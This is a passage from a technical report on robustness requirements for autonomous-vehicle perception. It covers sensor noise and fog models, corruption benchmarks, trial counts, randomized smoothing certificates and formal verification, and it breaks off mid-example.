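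*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) sorts faults by origin instead, which helps determine which safety standard applies. Hardware, calibration and software faults fall under ISO 26262, and environmental effects fall under ISO 21448. A fifth category covers combinations. The paper's free toolkit has 94 routines (41 for cameras, 27 for lidar and 26 for radar), each with four severity levels. It can apply a fault to consecutive frames, which matters because persistent misses defeat a tracker. However, the routines only imitate symptoms, so a developer still has to work out which severity level corresponds to, for example, a winter of road salt.

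### Noise and blur in a camera

The usual model of camera noise comes from EMVA 1288, a standard for measuring cameras that the European Machine Vision Association, EMVA (2021), publishes. If light frees μ electrons on average in one sensor element, the variance of the resulting grey value is

σ² = K²(σ_d² + μ) + 1/12.

Here K is the number of grey levels per electron, and σ_d is the read noise, which the electronics add even in darkness. The μ inside the brackets is the shot noise, and 1/12 is the effect of rounding to whole grey levels.

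If the read noise is 5 electrons and we ignore rounding, the total noise at a signal of 10 electrons is 59% of the signal, compared with 32% from shot noise alone. In bright light the read noise hardly matters, but an element with 10,000 electrons is still about 17 times noisier in absolute terms than one with 10. Adding Gaussian noise of one fixed strength to every pixel, as many laboratory tests do, is therefore wrong for a raw image that contains both headlights and shadows.

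EMVA limits the formula to raw data, because later steps such as demosaicing and sharpening violate its assumption that noise is independent from pixel to pixel. A noise requirement should therefore specify whether the noise enters before or after the image signal processor. The processor's settings matter too, because manufacturers typically tune them for human eyes, as *Same Scene, Different Pipeline* (2026) points out.

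Blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours:

x′(i, j) = Σ α(k, l) · x(i + k, j + l),

where the weights α add up to 1. For an image out of focus, the weights usually follow a bell curve whose width is the parameter. A width of 2 pixels is a tenth of the height of SMIRK's pedestrian at 80 metres, who is only 20 pixels tall, but a fortieth of the height of the same person at 20 metres. Motion blur is a streak instead, as long as the object's speed across the image multiplied by the exposure time.

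A camera can't reduce noise and motion blur independently. Deegan and Jones describe this trade-off in *Optimizing Camera Exposure Time for Automotive Applications*. A longer exposure collects more light but smears whatever moves. An object crossing the image at 300 pixels per second leaves a 6-pixel streak in a 20-millisecond exposure. Halving the exposure halves both the streak and the light, which makes shot noise about 41% larger relative to the signal. A test grid that varies noise and blur separately will include night images with little of either, which the real camera may be unable to take.

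### Fog, lidar range and radar interference

Fog removes light coming from an object and adds light that the droplets scatter towards the camera. The standard formula for a pixel showing an object at distance d is

I = J·e^(−βd) + A·(1 − e^(−βd)),

where J is the object's brightness in clear air, A is the brightness of the fog and β is the fraction of light lost per metre over short distances. Meteorologists' visibility is roughly 3/β, so β = 0.02 corresponds to about 150 metres. In that fog, a pedestrian at 20 metres keeps 67% of the original contrast with the background fog, and one at 80 metres keeps 20%.

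*DeepCert* (Paterson, Wu and colleagues, 2021), a method for checking image classifiers against haze, blur and contrast changes, simplifies this to x′ = (1 − ε)x + εC, with one haze level ε and one haze colour C for the whole image. The simplification is reasonable for its test images, which are small pictures of single speed signs, because the whole sign is at one distance. In a road scene with β = 0.02, ε should be 0.33 at 20 metres and 0.80 at 80 metres, so any single value makes nearby objects too faint or distant ones too clear.

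A lidar pulse crosses the fog twice, so the power that returns is proportional to

ρ·e^(−2βd) / d²,

where ρ is the target's reflectivity. The lidar loses the point when this power falls below its detection threshold. Suppose a target is just detectable at 150 metres in clear air, the minimum range for lane keeping at 130 km/h. If the fog weakens laser light as much as visible light, β = 0.02 reduces the range to about 52 metres. For a target that reflects a tenth as much, such as dark clothing, the range is about 47 metres in clear air and 27 in fog. Lambertenghi and colleagues' random removal of points depends only on distance, so it treats a black coat and a white van alike.

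*Predicting the Influence of Adverse Weather on Pedestrian Detection* (2024) classes loss of signal power as the primary effect of bad weather on lidar and radar. It lists droplets on the sensor, reflections from the rain itself and changes in the target's reflectivity as secondary effects. Many current models include only the power loss, so they can lose real points in fog but never create false ones.

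Radar interference depends on a similar comparison of powers. An echo travels out and back, so its power falls with the fourth power of the distance R to the target. A signal from another car's radar makes the trip once, and its power falls with the square of that car's distance D. For two identical radars pointing at each other, the ratio of echo to interference is

S / I = s·D² / (4πR⁴),

where s is the target's radar cross-section, a measure of how strongly it reflects. With a pedestrian of 1 square metre and the other radar both 50 metres away, the interference is about 30,000 times stronger than the echo. Signal processing rejects most of it, because the other radar rarely sweeps through the same frequencies at the same moment. If a fraction κ remains, detection depends on S / (N + κI), where N is the radar's own noise. A convenient test parameter is the rise in this total noise. Because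 of the fourth power, a tenfold rise reduces the detection range to 56% of its normal value. This version omits the rare case in which the two sweeps match and the radar reports an object that doesn't exist.

### Matching the range to real weather

Even a good formula needs a realistic range. The simulated rain in Chan, Dhadyalla and Donzella's experiment stopped at 7 mm per hour because the measurements behind the rain model went no further, so that limit may not match how hard it rains where the car will drive. The averaging time also matters, because ten minutes at 42 mm per hour followed by fifty dry minutes averages 7 mm per hour.

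The Met Office and National Physical Laboratory's *Assessing the ODD of AV perception sensors with confidence* (2024) shows that rainfall rate is a poor parameter even when the averaging time is fixed. Researchers measured raindrop sizes at Cardington in England and elsewhere in Britain, then calculated how much each rainfall would weaken the signal of a 77 GHz car radar. The same rainfall rate could give widely different losses, because drop size affects the loss differently from the amount of water. Engineers commonly assume a standard mix of drop sizes, which gives only one loss for each rate and hides this variation. The difference matters mainly near the limit of the radar's range, which is where the boundary of the operational design domain has to be set.

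In their lidar measurements on 20 October 2022, three identical targets stood 16, 53 and 69 metres from the sensor in practically the same weather, which went from a downpour to lighter rain and then fog. At times the signal from one target rose while another's fell and the third's stayed the same, probably because of small differences in viewing angle and condensation on the surfaces. The two institutes conclude that a car checking whether it is within its domain has to allow for error in the boundary as well as in its weather reading. A requirement should therefore translate "rain up to 7 mm per hour" into a range of signal losses, including the severe ones, rather than the average loss at that rate.

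Paola Iacomussi, a measurement scientist interviewed in AutoSens' *Measuring Trust*, says that simulations commonly treat sensor and weather data as exact, without carrying the measurement error through to the network. Calibrating millions of production sensors one by one is unrealistic, so researchers are looking at statistical calibration of large batches. According to TechWorks' *Sim4CAMSens project final report* (2026), the British project Sim4CAMSens collected laboratory, field and test-track data on noise factors between 2023 and 2025 to build and check sensor models, and has funding to continue.

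### Standards for measuring the sensor

Standards offer more help with measuring a camera than with deciding how good it must be. The main one for cars is IEEE 2020-2024, which is in force. IEEE (2025), the engineering association, approved it in December 2024 and published it in March 2025. Imatest, a test-software company that helped write the standard, lists its seven performance indicators in *IEEE 2020-2024 standard*: flare, geometric calibration, noise, dynamic range, spatial frequency response (a measure of sharpness), flicker and contrast. According to the IEEE Standards Association's *P2020*, the purpose is to specify methods and metrics so that carmakers and suppliers can compare results.

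EMVA 1288 is older and covers machine-vision cameras of all kinds. Its 2021 release has two parts, one for cameras whose output is proportional to the light they receive and one for the rest. EMVA proposed the standard to ISO in 2023. The ISO version, ISO 24942 (*Cameras and image sensors used for machine vision applications*), was at the committee-draft stage in April 2026.

The draft standard ISO 11010-2 (ISO, 2025) classifies simulation models of cameras, radar, lidar and ultrasonic sensors. This edition leaves specific sensor effects out of the classification, so two models could have the same designation even if only one simulates fog.

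A good score on an image-quality standard doesn't guarantee good detection. Donzella (2025) challenges the assumption that better-looking images help a machine, since people and neural networks use different features of an image. The standards are still useful because they supply measured values of K, σ_d and sharpness, so the formulas above don't have to rely on guesses.

### How much loss to permit

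The permitted loss should be based on what the vehicle needs. For example, a car using SMIRK at 70 km/h in fog that has left the road damp needs about 48 metres to stop if it brakes at 5 metres per second squared after a half-second delay. Detection at 60 metres leaves a margin of 12 metres, so a fog requirement could read as follows.

In daylight fog with β between 0 and 0.02 per metre, the detector shall find at least 93% of pedestrians up to 60 metres ahead, and in 99% of runs of five consecutive frames it shall miss a pedestrian in no more than one frame.

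SMIRK's original requirement applies up to 80 metres, so this version shortens the range by 20 metres but keeps the same detection rate. It follows the form that Shahbeigi and colleagues recommend, a performance requirement tied to a bounded set of conditions. A tester can now show that a system doesn't meet the requirement, and an assessor can dispute each number separately, for instance by asking why the fog limit is a visibility of 150 metres, or whether the brakes can decelerate the vehicle at 5 metres per second squared on wet leaves.

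### Three ways to write the set

The fog requirement describes its inputs with a physical formula. Developers can also describe inputs with a norm ball or a probability distribution, and the choice affects what a passed test or a certificate means.

Defining a norm ball requires no knowledge of the sensor, but the ball includes patterns that no weather or circuit would produce. A ball large enough to include ordinary fog is useless. Take a dark coat with a brightness of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, seen at 80 metres through fog with β = 0.02 and a brightness of 0.8. The fog raises the coat's brightness to about 0.66, a change of 0.56. An ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.56 around any image contains a uniform mid-grey picture, since no pixel is more than 0.5 away from mid-grey. A detector that was stable over the whole ball around each image would therefore have to give the same answer for a road with a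 pedestrian and an empty one.

Paterson and colleagues found that the two descriptions can also rank networks differently. On one speed sign, the first of two small networks tolerated a smaller ℓ∞ change than the second (0.002 against 0.006) but more haze (0.623 against 0.525). On another sign, the ℓ∞ figures were equal, but one network tolerated twice as much haze as the other. These examples were selected from 30 images, so they show that the rankings can disagree but not how often.

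A physical family contains the images g(x, θ) for every θ in a stated range, where θ might be fog density or blur width. It can include very large changes without including a blank grey picture, and an engineer can relate θ to the weather. However, the images inherit the formula's errors and omissions. Uniform haze puts too much fog on nearby objects, fog added to a sunny photograph leaves hard shadows that real fog would have removed, and the formula may leave out effects such as droplets on the lens. Researchers testing a steering network in the CARLA driving simulator avoided uniform haze by using pairs of clear and foggy images of the same scene. Such pairs require a simulator or photographs of the same scene in both conditions, which can take a long time to collect. A developer can also place a small norm ball around each g(x, θ) to allow for minor errors in the formula.

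A requirement can assign a probability to each disturbance and limit how often the output may leave its tolerance. This suits electronic noise, which is random, better than it suits weather. If fog fills 1% of driving hours, a detector that always fails in fog but works otherwise still meets a requirement to work 98% of the time. The developer should therefore set a separate limit for fog. Common distributions also allow impossible values, such as Gaussian noise that makes a black pixel darker than black. These distributions often treat frames as independent, even though a scratch is more dangerous than grain because it persists from frame to frame.

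### Random noise and the worst case

The gap between a distribution and a norm ball is much larger than intuition suggests. A colour image of 640 by 480 pixels has 640 × 480 × 3 = 921,600 values. Add independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2/255, or two grey levels, to each of them. The ℓ2 length of the noise is very nearly

(2/255) × √921,600 = (2/255) × 960 ≈ 7.5.

A linear unit computes w·x from the whole image x, where w is its list of weights. Noise δ shifts the unit's output by w·δ, which has a standard deviation of (2/255)‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the ℓ2 length of w. The worst perturbation of the same length as δ points in the direction of w and shifts the output by 7.5‖w‖, or 960 times that standard deviation.

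The worst perturbation need not look any stronger than random noise. If all the weights have the same size, both change every value by two grey levels. But the worst perturbation gives each change the sign that pushes the output in the same direction, whereas the effects of random changes mostly cancel. Random noise would match this perturbation only if all 921,600 independent signs happened to be right.

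The factor depends on how many input values a unit reads. A unit in the first layer of a convolutional network might read a patch of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours, or 27 values. If noise and a worst-case perturbation have equal length within that patch, the factor is √27, or about 5. A whole network has a large factor because its output depends on the whole image.

*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proves the √d factor for linear classifiers with d inputs. Real networks aren't linear, but Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extend the result to nonlinear classifiers whose decision boundary, the surface where the answer changes, is nearly flat. For an image of 921,600 values, their theorem requires a boundary so flat that its radius of curvature is at least 4.6 million times its distance from the image. Their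 experiments on the image classifiers of the time still matched the predicted factor closely, so the flatness condition is probably stricter than necessary.

Fawzi and colleagues also studied disturbances between the two extremes, in which an attacker chooses the worst perturbation within m randomly selected directions. The factor then becomes √(d/m). With 1% of the directions, the attacker needs a perturbation 10 times as long as the unrestricted worst case, while random noise would have to be 960 times as long. A mostly random disturbance can therefore still be dangerous if someone controls a small part of it.

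"Robust to noise" and "robust to the worst case" are different requirements, and a developer has to say which one applies. A certificate for every perturbation of length up to 7.6 would cover practically all of the noise in this example, because the noise's length hardly varies between frames. But it would also require stability against shifts hundreds of times larger than the noise ever causes, so a network could work well with a grainy camera and still fail to earn it. Passing a noise test is no evidence that a network can resist an attacker, because an attacker can cause the same shift that noise typically causes in a whole-image linear unit with a perturbation 960 times shorter.

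## Statistical evidence from degraded data and added noise

The most direct way to check a robustness requirement is to run the network on degraded data and count its mistakes, which supports a claim about how often it fails. Randomized smoothing also relies on sampling, but it uses many noisy copies of one image to certify a radius within which the output will not change. This radius is far smaller than the changes weather causes, which is a problem for driving.

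### Corruption benchmarks

A corruption test starts with recorded scenes in which people have labeled every object. The tester scores the detector on the clean recordings, degrades the same recordings with one type of corruption at several severities, and scores the detector again at each severity. The scenes and labels stay the same, so any change in the score comes from the corruption.

The usual score is average precision. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that match a real object, and recall is the share of real objects it finds. A box typically matches if its intersection over union (IoU) with the true box, the area they share divided by the area they cover together, exceeds a limit such as 0.5. Accepting boxes with lower confidence scores finds more objects but usually adds false ones, so average precision summarises precision over the whole range of recall. Averaging over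 classes such as cars and pedestrians gives the mean average precision, or mAP. The loss relative to clean performance is

(mAP_clean − mAP_corrupted) / mAP_clean.

A vehicle accepts boxes above one fixed confidence score, so a 10% loss in mAP doesn't mean that it misses 10% more pedestrians.

Many of these tests use the driving datasets KITTI, which has a front camera view and lidar, and nuScenes, which has six cameras and a 32-laser lidar. *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (2026) evaluates detectors on KITTI-C and nuScenes-C, versions of these datasets that together include 27 corruptions.

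*MambaFusion* (2026) reports results for a camera-lidar fusion detector on 20 nuScenes-C corruptions. Its mAP fell from 74.9 on clean data to an average of 68.5 on corrupted data, a relative loss of 8.55%. An earlier detector, RoboFusion, started at 69.9 and lost 8.58%. The two are about equally robust by relative loss, but MambaFusion scores 4.6 points higher on the corrupted data. The difference also varies with the weather. MambaFusion was 1.7 points ahead of RoboFusion in rain but 0.5 behind in fog and 1.9 behind in snow. A developer whose operational design domain includes long winters might therefore reasonably choose RoboFusion despite its lower average.

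Snow is hard for a fused detector because it degrades both sensors at once, and not every benchmark reproduces this. *Post Fusion Bird's Eye View Feature Stabilization for Robust Multimodal 3D Detection* (2026) uses eight corruptions at three severities. Its single-sensor tests corrupt either all six cameras or the lidar, which shows whether the detector can rely on the sensor left clean. *SB-BEVFusion* (2026) also covers the case where one sensor's data is missing. *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2026) adds snow, fog and motion blur to camera and lidar data together, at the same severity level. This is closer to a real storm, although the same severity level may not represent the same physical fog for both sensors.

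*A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (Mohamed and Huang, 2026) solves this problem by deriving both effects from a single visibility distance in metres. It adds this fog to camera images from the Waymo Open Dataset, with about 270,000 images for training and 150,000 for testing. A detector trained and tested in clear weather reached an mAP of about 0.335. One trained and tested in simulated fog with 150 metres of visibility, the limit in the previous section's fog requirement, reached 0.319.

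### Synthetic and real weather

Mohamed and Huang then ran their detectors on 1,140 photographs taken in real fog. The detector trained only in clear weather scored 0.065, the one trained on fog of a single density 0.063, and the one trained on five densities 0.059. The clear-weather detector's score had dropped noticeably in simulated fog, so a developer relying on the simulation would have expected the fog-trained detectors to score higher. The photographs also came from different roads than the training images, which partly explains the very low scores. But this difference affected all three detectors, and training on synthetic fog gave no advantage. Training with an older fog simulator gave no advantage either, with the clear-weather and fog-trained detectors both scoring 0.060.

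More realistic simulated fog may not produce better detectors. People judged Mohamed and Huang's fog more realistic than the older simulator's in 93% of 440 side-by-side comparisons. However, detectors trained first on one or the other kind of simulated fog and then on real fog did not differ significantly.

Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* They studied segmentation networks, which assign every pixel to a class such as road or person. All the networks had been trained on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes. They scored each network on Cityscapes images with 15 synthetic corruptions at the middle severity, and on ACDC, which contains photographs taken at night and in real fog, rain and snow. Across the networks, the average score on the synthetic corruptions had a correlation of 0.759 with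 the ACDC score, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

For single conditions, the correlation ranged from 0.867 for snow to 0.270 for synthetic brightness against real night. Fog was at 0.349, so synthetic fog accounts for only about 12% of the variation between networks in real fog. Synthetic frost, which lays a semi-transparent picture of ice over the image, predicted performance in real fog better, with a correlation of 0.680. The standard synthetic fog is a random cloud pattern that ignores distance, which may explain part of the mismatch. The standard brightness corruption makes images lighter, so its poor match with night is to be expected.

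Agnihotri and colleagues' conclusion that testers need not photograph bad weather is too strong for a vehicle that will drive in fog or at night. A correlation between synthetic and real results also shows only how networks compare with one another. It could be perfect even if every network lost twice as much accuracy in real fog as in synthetic fog, and a requirement such as "detecting at least 93% of pedestrians" depends on the actual loss. *FogDrive* (2026), a simulated data set with three calibrated fog densities, offers the sounder advice to confirm any result on real measurements before applying it to real fog. Synthetic corruption is best for finding weaknesses with little effort and for comparing versions of a network, with real recordings used to check the figures in a safety case.

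### How many trials a claim needs

Suppose a detector makes no mistakes in n independent trials. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of such a clean run would be (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below p, the tester needs this chance to be no more than 5%, so

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p.

Showing that a failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials with no failures, or about 47,000 with one. Less demanding claims need far fewer trials. SMIRK's requirement that 99% of five-frame runs contain no more than one miss would need about 300 runs, all within that limit. Detecting 950 out of 1,000 pedestrians is enough to show a detection rate above 93%.

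A camera running at 30 frames a second records 30,000 frames in under 17 minutes, but these are not 30,000 independent trials. Successive frames show the same pedestrian in the same coat under the same light, so if the detector succeeds on one it will probably succeed on the next. Statisticians allow for this with an effective sample size,

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the number of frames in each clip and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two frames from the same clip. With 100 clips of 300 frames and ρ = 0.5, the 30,000 frames are worth about 200 independent ones. A clean run would then show only that the failure rate is below about 1.5%. A tester who sees no failures can't estimate ρ from them either, so the cautious choice is to count each encounter with a pedestrian as one trial.

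The same reasoning applies to corruption benchmarks. The nuScenes validation set has 150 scenes. Applying 20 corruptions produces 3,000 degraded scenes, but they show only 150 stretches of road. Even if a detector handled all 150 perfectly under one corruption, the result would not support claiming a failure rate below 2% per scene for that corruption.

A test result also holds only for the mix of conditions in the sample. If 1% of 30,000 independent encounters take place in fog, those 300 are enough to bound the failure rate in fog at 1% but not at 1 in 10,000. The unit of the claim matters too, since at 30 frames a second a miss rate of 1 in 10,000 frames means about 11 missed frames an hour.

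### Choosing which situations to test

Random sampling wastes effort on ordinary conditions, so testers also need to check that they have not missed unusual ones. For conventional software, they often measure the share of the code that their tests run. That measure is nearly useless for a typical neural network, because every image passes through the same code. Situation coverage instead measures the share of relevant external situations that the tests include.

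Shahbeigi and colleagues designed their grid of camera degradations for writing requirements, but testers can also use it to track which combinations of conditions they have tested, such as a misplaced camera with a heavily obstructed lens. Testing all 81 million combinations across the five categories is impossible. A practical alternative is to test every pair of situations from different categories. This takes at least 7,776 tests, the product of the sizes of the two largest categories (72 and 108), and would reveal many of the interactions that testing one situation at a time misses.

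The grid leaves out factors that affect only the frame rate or cause dropped frames, because these do not change the image the network receives. This is reasonable for requirements on the network, but a dropped frame gives a tracker the same input as a missed detection, so tests of the whole system should include these factors.

Full coverage shows only that the tester has tried each situation, perhaps once. To obtain a failure rate, the tester has to estimate the rate p_i in each situation and weight it by how often the vehicle meets that situation:

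p = Σ w_i p_i.

The weights w_i have to come from traffic and weather records. Using coverage and weights together works well because coverage keeps rare situations from being overlooked, while the weights stop them from dominating the total. However, showing a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 in each of the 252 situations listed within the grid's categories would take about 7.6 million independent trials.

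### Probabilistic robustness

Corruption benchmarks average over many images. Probabilistic robustness begins with a single image x and concerns how often random perturbations change the network's answer. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, defines it as

PR(x, γ) = P[f(x′) = f(x)],

where the tester draws x′ at random from a chosen distribution of perturbations no larger than γ. Zhao considers this measure more practical than a worst-case one where nobody is attacking the system, because a small enough risk is then acceptable. That is convincing for electronic noise but less so for a lasting fault such as a scratched lens.

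Averaging PR over images gives a single figure for the network, but it can hide consistent failures on particular images. A network with a PR of 0.999 on each of 1,000 images has the same average as one with a PR of 1 on 999 images and 0 on the last. The first fails occasionally on any scene, which a tracker can compensate for, while the second fails every time on one particular scene. Zhao lists measures that focus on the worst cases, such as conditional value-at-risk, which averages only over the tail. Over the worst 1% of images, the first network averages 0.999 and the second 0.9.

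Estimating very small probabilities by plain sampling takes millions of runs. Multilevel splitting needs fewer because it breaks a rare event into less rare steps. The tester draws 1,000 noisy copies, keeps the tenth that come closest to changing the network's decision, generates 1,000 new copies from those, and repeats. If the decision changes after about six rounds, the probability is roughly 0.1⁶, or one in a million, and estimating it has taken a few thousand runs. Of the 15 entries in Zhao's table of estimation methods, 12 deal purely with image classification and none with object detection, so a vehicle developer would have to adapt the methods.

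*Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs* (2026) proposes a measure for networks whose outputs are quantities. Levene and Harris add Gaussian noise of strength σ to a test set many times and find the smallest θ such that the mean squared error stays at or below θ in 95% of the repetitions. Plotting θ against σ gives a robustness curve, which shows where errors begin to grow quickly. They tested the measure on small medical data sets and handwritten digits. It would suit a network that estimates distance, but averaging can hide a rare large error. If 999 estimates are exact and one is wrong by 30 metres, the root mean squared error is only 0.95 metres.

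All these methods, like the sampling that the draft ISO/IEC 24029-3 covers, estimate how often a network fails under the disturbances the tester chose, but they don't guarantee the network's answer for every input in a set.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing provides such a guarantee by adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the image, running the network on each, and returning the most common answer. This smoothed classifier changes its answer only when enough of the network's individual answers change, so a small perturbation of the image can't flip it abruptly.

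Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out exactly how much perturbation it can withstand. Write Φ(z) for the probability that a standard Gaussian value falls below z, so that Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) ≈ 2.33. Suppose the winning answer gets a share p of the votes. A perturbation δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. Among all networks that give the winner a share p on the original cloud, the one that loses the most votes has a flat decision boundary at right angles to δ. Its share falls to

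Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ),

which stays above one half as long as δ is shorter than

R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

Since this holds for the worst possible network, it holds for the real one, whatever its size or design. A larger R cannot be guaranteed from p alone, because the network with the flat boundary would change its answer just outside R.

Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They first classify 100 noisy copies of the input to find the likely top class. They then classify 100,000 fresh copies, count how often that class appears, and use a standard statistical formula to convert the count into a lower bound on p that holds with 99.9% confidence. If the bound is above one half, the procedure returns the class and the radius; otherwise it abstains. The certificate is therefore probabilistic, with at most a 0.1% chance that the procedure returns a radius that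 is too large.

Take σ = 0.25, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and suppose all 100,000 copies agree. The lower bound on p is 0.001^(1/100,000) ≈ 0.99993, and Φ⁻¹ of that is about 3.81, so

R ≈ 0.25 × 3.81 ≈ 0.95.

No image can have a larger radius with these settings. If 1% of the copies disagree, the radius drops to about 0.57. Using 10 million copies instead of 100,000 raises the maximum only to about 1.21.

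Certifying every frame this way requires too much computation for live driving. At 30 frames a second, 100,000 copies per frame require 3 million network passes every second. Certifying one image took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds on a 2018 graphics processor. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with calculation and reduces the computation nearly tenfold, which would still leave the equivalent of about 300,000 passes a second.

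A developer could instead certify a set of test images in the laboratory and use fewer votes on the road. With 100 votes, Cohen and colleagues' classifier took 0.15 seconds per image and abstained on 12% of them. The vehicle would still have to vote, because the certificate applies to the smoothed classifier and not to the network inside it. The laboratory certificates would also cover only the test images, so they would give no radius for a new frame.

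The 0.1% error chance applies to every frame, so at 108,000 frames an hour it would allow up to 108 false certificates an hour. Reducing the error chance to one in a billion lowers the radius in the example only from 0.95 to about 0.88.

### Boxes, pixels and fused sensors

A detector returns numerical coordinates, so a majority vote over noisy copies of the image is not suitable. In *Detection as Regression*, Chiang, Curry and colleagues (2020) instead take the median of each coordinate over the noisy copies, because a few outlying boxes affect the median less than the mean. For a perturbation shorter than ε, the median coordinate must stay between the Φ(−ε/σ) and Φ(ε/σ) percentiles of the values seen under noise. With their settings of ε = 0.36 and σ = 0.25, these are the 7.5th and 92.5th percentiles. If those percentiles for the left edge of a box are at pixels 100 and 104, no perturbation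 shorter than 0.36 can move the median edge outside that range.

The number and order of boxes also vary between noisy copies, so the method sorts them by location and class before taking medians. It also removes some of the noise before detection. On 5,000 everyday photographs, the YOLOv3 detector had an average precision of 48.7%, which smoothing reduced to 31.9%. The certified figure, which counts only boxes that keep an IoU above 0.5 in the worst case, was 4.2%. Two stronger detectors had certified figures below 2%. The guarantee is probably pessimistic, since an attack on the smoothed detector reduced recall by only 1.1%.

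Distant pedestrians would be especially hard to certify because a sideways shift of more than 2.3 pixels brings the IoU of a 7-pixel-wide box below 0.5. Chiang and colleagues used 2,000 copies per image, which would require 60,000 passes a second for video at 30 frames a second. *LipSSD* (2026), a paper on less sensitive detectors, describes such methods as difficult to deploy where delay matters.

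Randomized smoothing suits segmentation better because each pixel's class can be decided by majority vote over noisy copies of the image. Fischer, Baader and Vechev explain in *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (2021) that the main complication is the number of simultaneous tests. With two million pixels and a 0.1% error chance for each, an image could contain 2,000 false certificates, so their method, SegCertify, limits the chance of any false certificate in the whole image. It also abstains on unstable pixels so that they don't prevent it from certifying the rest.

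Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing*, tested SegCertify on 200 images from each of several data sets. On Cityscapes, it certified the correct class for 89% of pixels at a radius of 0.17 and for 36% at 0.82. On ACDC, which contains images taken in real bad weather, the figures were 67% and 22%. Their own method certifies a broader class when the exact one is unstable, such as "vehicle" when the votes are split between car and truck. At the larger radius on ACDC, this reduced the share of pixels without a certificate from 39% to 31%. The broader label is nearly as useful for a planner that only checks whether the way is blocked.

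Each ACDC certificate guarantees that a small further change to a photograph already taken in fog will not alter the network's answer, but it does not cover the effect of the fog itself. Certifying images from real bad weather is still more relevant to driving than certifying clean ones, because the network has the least margin in such weather.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *COMMIT*, extended smoothing to detectors that fuse camera and lidar. The two sensors need different amounts of noise, σ_x for the image and σ_p for the lidar points. If the image changes by M_x and the points by M_p, the quantity ε/σ in the median formula becomes

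√(M_x²/σ_x² + M_p²/σ_p²).

In the CARLA simulator, Huang and colleagues certified that a fused detector would still find the car ahead if that car turned or moved away. For turning, they reached 100% certified detection and a certified IoU score of 53%. These movements change the true scene, so they aren't perturbations in the sense used here, but the technique matters because they change the sensor data by far more than any certified radius. The technique divides the range of angles into tiny steps, smooths the detector at each step, and uses the small radii to cover the angles in between. The guarantee depends on an assumption about how the data changes within each step, which Huang and colleagues checked by experiment but did not prove.

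### The radius compared with weather

For a colour image of 640 by 480 pixels, a radius of 0.95 allows a change of about a quarter of a grey level if the change is spread evenly over all 921,600 values. The sensor noise of two grey levels in the previous section had a length about eight times the radius. Fog exceeds the radius even if it affects only the pedestrian. If fog brightens a dark coat covering 140 pixels by 0.56, as in the earlier example at 80 metres, the change has a length of about 11.5, or about 12 times the radius.

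Increasing σ enlarges the radius but makes the noisy images harder to recognise. On ImageNet, a large set of everyday photographs, Cohen and colleagues certified the correct answer for 49% of images at a radius of 0.5, 19% at 2 and 12% at 3. They also note that higher-resolution images tolerate more noise, because the eye or the network can average over more pixels. This helps with a nearby lorry but does little for a pedestrian only 20 pixels tall.

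The votes also show how the network handles random noise, which the radius does not measure. Noise with σ = 0.25 has a length of about 240 in this image, so a network that gives the same answer on 100,000 noisy copies can handle random noise far stronger than a normal camera produces. A developer concerned only with electronic noise can run the same test with noise of a realistic strength and report the result directly, without the radius.

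The stepwise technique of Huang and colleagues could in principle extend certificates to a fog formula. Suppose the densest fog in a requirement changes every value in the image by 0.4, a total distance of 384. With a radius of 0.36 around each step, as in Chiang and colleagues' experiment, a tester would need at least 530 fog densities. At 2,000 copies each, that is about a million network passes per scene, or 18 minutes on a processor that runs 1,000 passes a second. The detector would also have to be certified at every density, including the thickest fog, and YOLOv3's certified average precision was only 4.2% on ordinary photographs.

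## Proving bounds on a trained network

Randomized smoothing certifies the majority vote of a network over many noisy copies of an image. Formal verification, the subject of ISO/IEC 24029-2, uses the network's weights to certify the network itself, so the vehicle doesn't need to run a vote and the result has no sampling error. The difficulty is computing time, because fast methods sometimes fail to prove a true statement, and methods that can settle every case may take too long to be practical.

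### Complete and incomplete methods

A verifier takes a trained network, a set of inputs and a requirement on the output, for example that a distance estimate stays within two metres of its original value. It returns a proof, a counterexample (an input from the set that violates the requirement) or "unknown". A verifier is sound if it never reports a proof of a false statement, and complete if it also proves every true one given enough time. *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (Yuan, Wang and Su, 2023) observes that the usual tools are sound but most are not complete.

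An incomplete method calculates a range that certainly contains every possible output but may be wider than necessary. If the whole range meets the requirement, so does the network. If part of it does not, the developer can't tell whether the network is unsafe or the range is too wide.

A verifier proves something about a set of inputs only if the query covers that set. In *Robustness Verification of a Reinforcement Learning-based Agent for Automated Car Parking*, Bellotti, Berta and colleagues applied the complete verifier Marabou to a network that parks a simulated car using 61 lidar rays. They checked three recorded situations and then 1,000 noisy versions for each test. Each query fixed the input, so it established no more than running the network once would have. In one of the tests, noise led to a dangerous command in up to 11% of cases, which is a useful statistical finding but not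 a certificate. They left verifying input ranges to future work.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Take the network

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂),

with x₁ between 0.4 and 0.8 and x₂ between 0.2 and 0.6, and suppose the requirement is y ≥ 0.35.

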